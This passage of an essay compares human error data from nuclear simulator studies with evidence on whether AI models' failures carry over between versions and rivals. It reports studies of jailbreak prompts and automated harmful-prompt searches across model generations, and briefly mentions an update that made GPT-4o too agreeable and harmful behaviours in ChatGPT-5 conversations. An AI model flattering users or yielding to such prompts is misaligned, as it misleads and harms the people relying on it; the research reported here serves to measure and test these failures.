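Yang and colleagues concluded that the more complicated simulator raised the students' error rate but did not significantly change the operators'. But in the pooled counts, the students did equally well on both simulators, and the operators made half as many errors on the complicated one. The results probably differ because the two calculations weight people and scenarios differently.

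In both calculations, operators err less than students, and their advantage roughly doubles on the simulator that is more like a real plant. Swain and Guttmann's factor of two for novices falls inside this range. Students are an acceptable stand-in for operators if the answer only needs to be right to within a factor of ten, but not if it needs to be right to within a factor of two.

The average also conceals large differences between tasks. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has a database called HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction), which holds the errors of licensed Korean crews training on full simulators of their own control rooms. Park, Boring and Ulrich set its counts beside those from SHEEP. The first two columns of figures here come from the Compact Nuclear Simulator:

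| Task | Students | Operators | Crews on full simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an indicator | 22 of 1,754 (1.3%) | 10 of 1,786 (0.6%) | 19 of 9,572 (0.2%) |
| Working a simple control | 9 of 963 (0.9%) | 8 of 1,041 (0.8%) | 37 of 2,762 (1.3%) |
| Moving to another step of a procedure | 28 of 2,958 (0.9%) | 6 of 3,038 (0.2%) | 4 of 71 (5.6%) |
| Identifying the plant's overall state | 9 of 30 (30%) | 0 of 30 | 1 of 197 (0.5%) |
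| Controlling a changing process | 5 of 118 (4.2%) | 1 of 128 (0.8%) | 29 of 556 (5.2%) |

The comparison holds well for simple controls. Students, operators and full crews all fail about once in a hundred attempts, as one would expect if the errors are slips of attention or of the hand that professional experience does little to prevent. The comparison fails badly for identifying the state of the plant, which the students got wrong nearly a third of the time and the operators never got wrong, although 30 attempts each is not many. The operators had learned how a plant behaves through training and years on the job, and the students had not.

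Changing the simulator can affect error rates more than changing the person. On the Rancor simulator, operators made errors in 15 of 43 attempts (35%) at controlling a changing process, and students in 22 of 44 (50%). On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, operators failed at the task of the same name less than 1% of the time. The two tasks presumably have little in common beyond the name, so an analyst who applied one simulator's error rate to the other would be wrong by a factor of more than forty.

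Overall averages can also mislead by agreeing when the details differ. The pooled error rates were similar, at 0.65% for Rancor operators and 0.59% for HuREX crews. But the HuREX crews mostly left things out, with 131 omissions and 58 wrong actions, whereas the Rancor operators had 16 omissions and 38 wrong actions. Park, Boring and colleagues explain that a simple system offers less to forget, and that most of the wrong actions on Rancor were rule violations, such as moving to the next step before finishing the current one. The largest source of error in HuREX was supervisors directing other operators to work the controls, with 53 errors in 830 instructions, which can't happen on a simulator with one user.

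Crews can also catch their own errors. In HuREX's data from digital control rooms, crews corrected 15 of the 27 errors they made in gathering and reporting information, after either the person who made the error or a colleague noticed it. An analyst who applies a lone student's error rate to a crew has to estimate separately how many errors the crew would catch.

The groups may also respond differently to the same conditions. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students and 20 operators to rate their workload after each of six scenarios on Rancor. Higher workload went with more errors among the students (correlation 0.49). Among the operators the correlation was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. The students also found the work harder, and the researchers suggest that they were under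 pressure while the operators were comfortable. If so, an analyst who derived a weight for workload from the students' data would overstate its effect on operators.

### Merging data by complexity

One way around such mismatches is to stop relying on the names of tasks and to score each task for complexity instead. A Korean measure called TACOM does this from the text of the procedure. It combines scores for a task's scope (TS), meaning the amount of information and the number of actions, its structure (TR), meaning the logic of the steps and the knowledge they require, and its uncertainty (TU), meaning how hard it is to settle on a criterion for a decision:

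TACOM = √(0.621 × TS² + 0.239 × TR² + 0.140 × TU²)

One procedure step on Rancor has a scope of 3.144, a structure score of 1.799 and an uncertainty of 4.243, which gives a TACOM score of 3.071. Operators carried it out ten times and students nine times, and nobody made an error.

In *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2022) used these scores to compare Rancor with full simulators. They fitted curves for the chance that errors occur on a task, which they distinguish from the error probability. As the score rose from 4 to 5, this chance rose from about 0.2 to about 0.5 on the full simulators and about 0.6 on Rancor. The students' and operators' curves on Rancor were almost identical.

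This is some of the best evidence for transfer between groups, because task complexity made errors more likely in every group, and by similar amounts. The evidence is weaker when errors are separated by type. The groups' curves for wrong actions were still similar, but the effect of complexity on omissions depended on who was doing the task and where, and the researchers advise caution. An analyst could use TACOM to merge counts of all errors, but not to predict how often a crew will skip a step.

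### An American and a Korean estimate

SACADA, the US NRC's database of simulator training, and HuREX, its Korean counterpart, hold similar data. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *SACADA and HuREX part 2*, used each to estimate the error probability for the same emergency action, "feed and bleed". When all feedwater is lost, operators pump cold water into the reactor's cooling circuit and let hot fluid out through valves. Three analyses of the American data gave 1.9%, 3.9% and 6.1%, and the Korean data gave 3.9%.

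The Korean estimate falls in the middle of the American ones, which at first looks like a success. The widest gap, a factor of 3.2, is between two analyses of the same American data. Both divided the action into the same three parts. For the decision to begin, one used only records with an identical context and estimated 5.3%. The other also included records with similar contexts, which gave 4 failures in 1,169, or 0.34%. The choice of which records to include changed this part of the estimate by a factor of about 16.

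The agreement between the countries is also partly luck. The researchers first obtained an error probability of 7.8% from the Korean data, then halved it because a later step in the procedure gives the crew a chance to notice the failure. The figure of one half is an assumption with no data behind it. The crews' tasks also differed somewhat. The American plant had a conventional control room. The Korean plant had a fully digital one, used a different procedure, and required someone outside the control room to supply power to the valves. Kim and colleagues say these differences make it hard to draw conclusions from comparing the values.

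HuREX is meant for events that have the same operating environment as its data, including the procedures and the interface between people and machines. If the environment differs, the analyst has to investigate the difference in reliability and allow for it. *Considerations for generating meaningful HRA data* (Kim, 2020), which draws on more than 50,000 data points from two HuREX projects, explains that results from such data cannot count as generic because national and organisational cultures, plant behaviour, automation and interfaces vary too much. Even a full simulator does not quite reproduce the plant, since operators in training tended to be somewhat careless about small tasks with no direct effect on safety.

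HuREX's condition is much stricter than the NRC's practice of using error rates from pilots. Kim recommends measuring differences in procedures and displays where possible, whereas IDHEAS adjusts for them using its twenty factors.

### Whether everyone responds in the same direction

Psychologists have a partial reply to the institutional view. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The average effect is among the most reliable in psychology, but it could hide some people who are faster when word and ink conflict. Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder examined this possibility in *Developing Constraint in Bayesian Mixed Models* (2017).

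Haaf and Rouder compared statistical models rather than counting the people with a reversed effect, because noise in the measurements would make some people's effects look reversed by chance. One model allows people's true slowing to spread around an average in either direction, while another requires it to be above zero for every person. They calculated how well each model predicted the data in seven data sets from the Stroop task and two similar tasks. For Stroop, the data favoured the model in which everybody slows down, suggesting that the conflicting word slows everyone, though by different amounts.

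The result did not extend to every task. In the Simon task, people press a left or right key according to, for example, a shape's colour, and are usually slower when the shape appears on the opposite side from the correct key. Haaf and Rouder found that some people were truly faster in that case. Researchers therefore need to check whether each effect runs in the same direction for everyone. These experiments also measured differences of fractions of a second in ordinary volunteers' response times, which are quite different from errors in a control room.

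Still, much of the evidence on operators makes sense if we separate the direction of an effect from its size. Complexity made errors more likely for students, operators and full crews. Higher workload was associated with more errors in both students and operators, but much more weakly in operators. Stress may be an exception, since Joe and Boring note that moderate stress can improve performance and that a level that suits one operator may overwhelm another.

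If an effect has the same direction in everyone, an analyst can predict that it will raise the error rate of untested people. To predict by how much, the analyst also needs the size of the effect to vary between people only within known limits. Selection and training help to provide those limits by excluding the people likely to do worst and giving the rest the knowledge that the students lacked. The SHEEP students had already passed university courses in the subject, so the gap of 1.5 to 3.3 between them and the operators is weak evidence of how much people in general vary.

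Employers also have to control the workplace. They can hold procedures, displays and crew structure steady for years, which lets an old error count apply to a newly hired operator. If a plant replaces its control panels, the old counts no longer apply under HuREX's condition until somebody has measured the new panels' effect, even though the operators' minds stay the same.

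## The case that each new model version must be tested afresh

HuREX's condition implies that new control panels are enough to put old error counts in doubt. A developer that releases a new model version has in effect replaced the operator, which is a bigger change, so new weights should also put old error counts in doubt.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) defend a view like this for research on language models in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They argue that nobody can assume a new version will behave much like the old one, because even adding more training text from similar sources can change a model abruptly. They also hold that when a company can change its model without researchers knowing, findings reliably apply only to the version researchers tested, at the times they tested it.

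Training selects a model's weights only for how well they score on whatever it measures, and many different sets of weights score about equally well. Nothing in the training favours one of these sets over another, so two versions can have the same average score and still fail on different cases, or at different rates on work that the training never covered.

### Equally good models that disagree

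D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argued in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that neural network training is underspecified, meaning that the same procedure can produce many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the same kind as the training data. Those models can still behave differently on other data. Similarly, someone who checks only that two numbers add up to 10 can't tell 3 and 7 from 5 and 5, although multiplying them gives 21 in one case and 25 in the other.

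In one experiment, researchers trained a standard image-recognition network 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but any two of them typically labeled 16% of the test photographs differently. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on clean photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

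This is better evidence about particular cases than about error rates. A forecast of an 80% error rate, give or take a few percentage points, would be excellent by the standards of human reliability analysis. The networks also shared many errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have disagreed on at least 37% of the clean photographs.

Later studies found much the same in language models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, all on the same text. Runs of the same size generally had similar accuracy, but their agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were small, with at most 410 million weights.

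*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the two stages of training. The researchers trained three models from scratch on each of 25 collections of text, then gave every model the same safety post-training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. They tested these on 3,212 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals and recorded how often each prompt succeeded. Because the post-training teaches models to refuse, a failure to refuse can count as an error here.

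| What two models share | Correlation of failure rates, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same first-stage training run | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Retraining from scratch on the same text changed which prompts succeeded much more than switching to different text did. Chang and colleagues repeated one run on their own hardware with its original random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The new model was barely more similar to the original than one trained with a different seed would have been.

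This suggests that evidence about a model should carry over much better to a light update than to a new generation. But 0.984 is close to a best case for light updates, because only the order of the post-training examples differed, and developers who redo post-training usually change its content as well.

### What an average hides

Researchers who build search engines need to know how well a passage answers a query. They used to pay people to grade this, and now they often use a language model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, asked what happens when a newer version replaces the model doing the grading. They kept two sets of instructions fixed and ran 23 model versions from six product lines on passages that people had already graded from 0 to 3. One set asked for a grade directly. The other asked the model to rate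 how well the passage answered a list of questions, and the grade was derived from those ratings.

Newer versions were not consistently better. Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 56% to 36% on one set of queries with the direct instructions, but raised it from 39% to 45% with the question list. A developer who had tested the change with only one set of instructions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

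The upgrade from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 raised agreement from 47% to 54% on one set of queries and from 59% to 62% on the other, but in 5.7% of all judgements the new version was wrong where the old one had been right. Yu and colleagues describe the 5.7% as a share of the old version's correct judgements, but their figures add up only if it is a share of all judgements. In the GPT Mini upgrade, for example, they put the loss at 28%. The old version was right about 58% of the time, so losing 28% of its correct judgements would lower agreement by at most 16 points, but agreement fell by more than 20. The new Gemini version therefore got wrong between 10% and 12% of the judgements its predecessor had got right.

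The upgrade from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 shows how a better average can hide new failures. Yu and colleagues report the losses and the gains for this pair, which is enough to fill in a table for every 1,000 judgements, with some rounding:

| | Llama 3.1 right | Llama 3.1 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 right | 167 | 67 | 234 |
| Llama 3 wrong | 218 | 548 | 766 |
| Total | 385 | 615 | 1,000 |

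Llama 3.1 made 151 more correct judgements than Llama 3, having gained 218 and lost 67. The 67 regressions are 29% of everything Llama 3 had right, and the average doesn't show them. Some were probably lucky guesses by Llama 3, since its 234 correct judgements in 1,000 are about what random guessing among four grades would produce. But if the two versions' successes had been unrelated, Llama 3.1 would have lost about 144, so their successes overlapped more than chance would predict.

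In general, if p is the old version's accuracy, q the new version's, G the share of cases gained and L the share lost, then:

q = p + G − L

An evaluator who knows only p and q can calculate the difference between G and L, but not either one separately. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. The new version may have fixed half the old failures and added none, or fixed all of them and added half as many new ones. L can't be larger than 1 − q, though, so a very accurate new version can't have many regressions.

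Some apparent regressions are noise. When Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times, overall agreement barely moved, but individual judgements may still have changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, a single version gave a different answer on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeats. If accuracy stays level, at most half of those changes can be from right to wrong, which is 1.4% or 3.5%. Noise of that size could account for much or all of the 2.3% that Yu and colleagues found between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, but hardly for 5.7%, let alone 28%.

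Regressions would matter less if developers could predict where they would occur. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether this is possible on six pairs of old and new versions. Average accuracy rose in every pair, but after each update in the main comparison, the new version got some questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly. On one programming test, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these.

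The old version's confidence helps predict which answers an update will break on some tasks but not others. On one multiple-choice test, given one broken answer and one preserved answer, the old version was less confident in the broken one 74% to 84% of the time in the five main version pairs. On the programming problems the figure was 44% to 64%, not much better than chance. No other signal that Sheng and Lu tried worked for every task and update, so a developer can't safely limit retesting to the cases that look fragile. The size of the average improvement gives some indication of how many answers will break. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, found more regressions when it was small.

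### Weak points that moved

Prompts that exposed an old version's failures are an obvious starting point for testing the new one. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) studied how useful such prompts are, using four generations of Google's Gemma models. For each generation, Mitra ran an automated search for prompts that would draw a harmful answer, then tried the prompts it found on the other three.

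According to the November 2026 revision, prompts tested on the generation they were collected against succeeded 21% of the time for Gemma 1, 19% for Gemma 2, 34% for Gemma 3 and 12% for Gemma 4. Prompts replayed against a different generation succeeded only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. A developer who tested Gemma 3 only with prompts collected against other generations would have seen a success rate of 7% or less, about a fifth of the 34% that a new search found.

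The rise at Gemma 3 is suggestive, but this design could not have shown it to be statistically significant. Mitra ran the search three times per generation, each with a different random seed. Comparing two generations gives six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Two of those are the most extreme division and its mirror image, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. An earlier version of the paper reported lower p-values, but Mitra has withdrawn them because they resulted from a programming error.

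The method also partly explains why replayed prompts had little success. The search kept the prompts that worked best against its target, so they would probably do worse against almost any other model. The generations differ in size too, from 7 to 31 billion weights, and only the later two can process images. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and when Mitra had a larger model check 46 of those verdicts, it confirmed only 34. The study still gives a good reason not to be reassured when a new version resists old attacks.

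### Reasoning errors that came and went

So far the changes in average error rates have been small compared with the factor of ten that human reliability analysts often tolerate. A much larger change occurred in the early 2020s, in errors that people also make.

For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski wrote 150 puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, the number of bats in a cave doubles daily and fills the cave in 60 days, and the solver has to say when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, and the correct one is 59. They gave the puzzles to people and to a series of OpenAI models, which extends to GPT-4 in later revisions of the paper.

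| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-babbage | under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3-curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that made no sense. As the models grew, they began to fall for the trap, eventually more often than people do. The error then largely disappeared. Someone who had measured davinci-003 would have forecast failure on 95% of such puzzles, but ChatGPT-4 failed on 4%. Extrapolating the trend would not have given a better forecast, because until then larger models had fallen for the trap more often.

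According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 came from davinci-003 through further training for conversation. By the earlier distinctions, this was a light update within a model family, yet it cut the tempting errors from 80% to 15%. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that evidence about one version still applies to the next as long as both are built on the same underlying network.

The cause is only partly known. The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, and telling davinci-003 to use algebra reduced its tempting errors to 29%. But when Hagendorff and colleagues told ChatGPT-4 to answer as briefly as possible, it still got 88% right. They suggest that the newer models may have seen many similar puzzles in training.

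Their series ends with GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether later models still avoid these traps. Newer models still make errors that look like careless reading. When Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash classify the regressions across Gemini Flash versions under the direct instructions, it attributed 31% of them to a newer version giving too much weight to a single keyword or detail. The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found them reasonable. These regressions came from a different task than the puzzles, but they suggest that newer versions can acquire this sort of error as well as lose it.

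### Changes under an unchanged name

If evidence about a model applies only to the version tested, people who rely on that evidence need to know when the version changes. They often can't tell when a company runs the model on its own servers. Michaelov and colleagues cite the best-known example, in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60% between March and June 2023.

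*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None lets outsiders verify that the model they are using is the one in the company's published safety tests. Only Anthropic names the exact version it tested. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Such verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code calculated from its contents, so users can confirm that the model hasn't changed.

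A model's behaviour can change even when the company says its weights have not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) draws this conclusion from tests of a Claude model whose name, according to Anthropic, refers to a fixed version. In June the model used its extended reasoning on 59% of trials, and in a later round it did so on all of them. One of the measured biases halved, while another stayed exactly the same.

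Other reports are harder to interpret. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) compares its October 2025 tests of ChatGPT-5 with another group's tests from August, run through the same programming interface. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones about ten to one in August, and the ratio was roughly reversed in October. The comparison covers only 14 conversation openings and concerns the model's inclinations more than its error rate. But the older GPT-4o gave similar results both times, so different testing methods probably don't explain the change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests an unannounced change as the cause, although a single failure could easily be chance.

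Developers know when they change a model, but retesting it catches only the failures that somebody thought to test for. After an update made GPT-4o too agreeable, OpenAI said that its evaluations before release had generally looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

### When most cases stay the same

The obvious objection is that most answers stay the same after an update. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a model from a separate run failed 93% as often as the first model on the tenth of prompts that the first model failed most often. Larger models may also be less underspecified. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do.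 Chang and colleagues saw only a slight effect of this kind between 150 million and 1 billion weights, but today's commercial models are far larger.

Human reliability analysis also suggests a reply, since it never required two operators to fail on the same occasions. The pharmacy manager needed to know roughly how many prescriptions the newcomer would get wrong, not which ones. By that standard, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 networks are closer to exchangeable than any group of people in the SHEEP experiments. Disagreement on particular cases matters mainly to someone who relies on knowing which cases fail, such as a company whose staff double-check only the kinds of request that the old version handled badly.

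Whether the majority is enough depends on how low a failure rate one needs to claim. Suppose the old version fails on a share f of cases, and the new version fixes a share G of all cases and newly fails on a share L. The new version's failure rate is then f − G + L. Since G can't exceed f, that rate must lie between L and L + f.

Suppose the old version misfiles 20% of a company's emails and the update breaks 2% of all cases. The new version will misfile at most 22%, and a company that accepted the old rate can probably accept that. Suppose instead that the old version miscopies one dose in 1,000 and the update again breaks 2% of all cases. The new failure rate is at least 2%, twenty times the old one, even though about 98% of the answers are as good as before. The old record was accurate, but nearly all of the new failure rate comes from L, which the old record doesn't measure.

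A developer can measure L by testing the new version, or estimate it from earlier updates by assuming this one is similar. Testing is often easier because automatically graded trials are cheap to run. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the developer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such cases is below one in 1,000.

The case for starting afresh is therefore strongest where tests are quick to run and the tolerable failure rate is low, but not extremely low. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million in the same way would take about three million trials without a failure. No developer will run that many for every release if each trial is a software project that takes the model several hours.

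## The case that AI models share enough structure for evidence to transfer

When each trial of a new version takes hours, a developer can't show that failures are rare without drawing on evidence about older models. The argument that this evidence transfers has the same form as the argument that human error data carries over because people's minds are alike. Most developers train variants of one network design, the transformer, to predict much of the same public text, and then use similar post-training. If errors come from what the models have in common, such as a misconception repeated across the web, a model's successor should tend to get the same questions wrong, and perhaps a rival's model will too.

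This is easy to check, because researchers have already put the same questions to hundreds of models.

### How often two models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To find out whether they share errors, researchers can take just the questions both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among those at random would match a third of the time.

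Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made this comparison for two public leaderboards, which rank models by scores on fixed sets of questions. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, so models are less likely to agree by chance there.

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
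| Agreement by chance when both are wrong | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Actual agreement when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves for comparison. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65, even between models from different companies.

On Hugging Face, two models agreed 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and 8 points more often if they shared a base design. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13 or 14 points more often than two average models, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

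More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which supports the case for transfer because the newest models are usually the most accurate. Part of this effect may come from faulty answer keys. As models improve, they make fewer real errors, so questions whose official answer is wrong account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Good models will all be marked wrong on those questions for giving the same correct answer.

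Random choice is also a low bar. Many questions have one wrong option that tempts nearly everybody, and two models can both fall for it without being especially alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this. They ran 38 models five times each on ten benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. For each pair of models, they took the cases in which at least one was wrong and calculated the share in which both gave the same wrong answer. They compared it with the share to expect by chance:

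expected = [p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂)] × h

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates, and h is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models match on the same question. If the two models are wrong 30% and 40% of the time and h is 0.5, the expected share is (0.12/0.58) × 0.5, or 0.103. If the actual share is 0.25, the excess is (0.25 − 0.103)/(1 − 0.103), or 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real pairs averaged roughly 0.14, which is much less striking than the leaderboard figures.

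Which baseline to use depends on the purpose. Someone choosing models to check one another's work wants a pair that shares fewer errors than other pairs do, and should subtract the errors that every model makes. Those errors should stay in when someone applies evidence from earlier models to a new one, because the new model will probably also choose a wrong option that 36 models have chosen.

### Confident errors, forecasts and estimates

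A model's wrong answer may be a guess that it would not repeat. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied repeated errors by asking GPT-4.1 and three Claude models the same graduate-level science questions many times. Out of 46 questions, there were 15 that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, and they settled on the same wrong option for 10 of them. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 shared errors and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. To estimate how often answers would match by chance, Ding shuffled the wrong answers among the questions, which preserves any habit of favouring a particular letter. The match rates fell from 50–71% to 27–38%, although for Opus the difference could still be luck. Ding acknowledges that a few of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled.

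Forecasts avoid the problem of faulty answer keys because what happened determines the right answer. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

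These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give probabilities that are unrelated to each other or to the events, each set with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625, so the errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625), or 0.80. The range for people comes from earlier research, which may have measured errors differently.

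A simpler, more useful result in the same study is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Someone who had measured this bias in one model would have been right to expect it in the others, though the size of the bias differed.

Models also err in the same direction when making rough numerical estimates. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the average errors of 15 small models on the same questions correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme quantities. Models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

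Some questions seem to be too hard for every model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). The correlations between pairs of models would predict only 2.3%. The case for transfer depends on some problems being hard for every model, but these problems come from school competitions, and the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. So some of the 17 may well have a wrong official answer, or the grading program may have failed to recognise correct answers.

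A shared developer also made little difference in Chen's study. On a mix of easier tests, errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them, while on a harder test the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. If this holds generally, a developer can learn almost as much about where its next model will fail from a rival's current model as from its own.

A gap in capability matters much more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses to a prompt was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. So when one of them was wrong, any given other was also wrong roughly 60% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 8%.

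The errors of five small models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, barely predicted those of six strong models, which included three versions of Gemini. The small models were wrong 34% of the time and the strong ones 11%. The correlation between the two groups' errors was only 0.07. With error rates that far apart, it could not have exceeded about 0.5, but 0.07 is still very low. If a small model failed on a case, the chance that a strong model also failed on it would rise from 11% to about 14%.

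A much more capable new generation may be in the same position relative to the old one. Evidence about which cases models fail on would then transfer well between rival models released in the same month, but poorly from a model to its successor two years later.

### Item difficulty

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people, is a way to compare test-takers of different ability. A widely used version gives the probability of a correct answer as:

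P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting it right. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises around b. If a question has a difficulty of 2 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 2 gets it right half the time, a model with an ability of 0 gets it right 12% of the time, and a model with an ability of 4 gets it right 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the last two figures would be 0.2% and 99.8%.

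Researchers estimate a and b from the answers of many models and then hold them fixed, so a new model has to answer only a few questions. Suppose it gets a question of difficulty 0 right and one of difficulty 2 wrong, both with a discrimination of 1. These two results are most probable if its ability is 1. The formula then gives the model a 12% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 3 that it has never attempted, and it can be applied to every other question in the set. Nearly all the information in these predictions comes from older models, because the new model contributes only one number, its estimated ability.

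Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with about 5,000 questions. The benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look harmful, and tells the truth. They estimated each question's difficulty from a random three-quarters of the models, then predicted the remaining models' results from their answers to a few questions. They repeated this with 20 random splits.

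It worked well within a single benchmark. On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit each model, were enough to rank unseen models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did (correlations of 0.92 to 0.94).

A single overall safety ability described the models poorly. It accounted for 47% of the variation between them, compared with 77% for three abilities. Rivera and colleagues call these three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a good score on one benchmark predicted a bad score on another. An analyst who used one number to forecast an unseen model's results on every benchmark would therefore predict some of them in the wrong direction.

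The predictions were also imprecise. With 25 questions for each of the three abilities, the typical error in an unseen model's score was 4 to 7 percentage points, only slightly better than with 25 random questions. An error that size is acceptable if the failure rate is around 30%, but far too large to show whether the rate is one in 1,000.

Testing on a random subset of the models is easier than testing on the next release would be. Of the 192 models, 36 come from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, so many of the unseen models had close relatives among those used to estimate the questions' difficulty. The random splits also did not separate older models from newer ones. Rivera and colleagues caution that the same questions may not remain informative for future models.

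In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated question difficulty from 102 models, leaving out the six they meant to test and any related models. On one large benchmark, their method gave steadier scores than random selection did with fifty times as many questions, and the scores better predicted how the models would rank on a similar benchmark. This is good evidence that question difficulty carries over between developers, at least among models with up to 65 billion weights.

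Difficulty seems to carry over better than discrimination does. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used estimates from one language to choose questions for testing models in another. Arithmetic questions transferred well in every version of the method. On a general knowledge test, the method did clearly worse when it took discrimination into account than when it used difficulty alone.

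### What a single ability leaves out

If each model has a single ability level, the more able of two models should have the better chance on every question. This often fails for real models. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. A Phi model got 3,253 right and a DeepSeek model got 3,239, but exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 questions (37%). If their successes had been unrelated, that number would have been about 2,830, so their successes were related, but not very strongly.

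Rivera and colleagues found the same in safety tests. Of the 8,911 pairs of models they compared, 41 had abilities too close for a 40-question test to distinguish. Those pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 questions, around a fifth of the total. Some of this disagreement is noise, since a model asked the same questions again typically changed its result on 2.8% of them in one benchmark and 25% in another.

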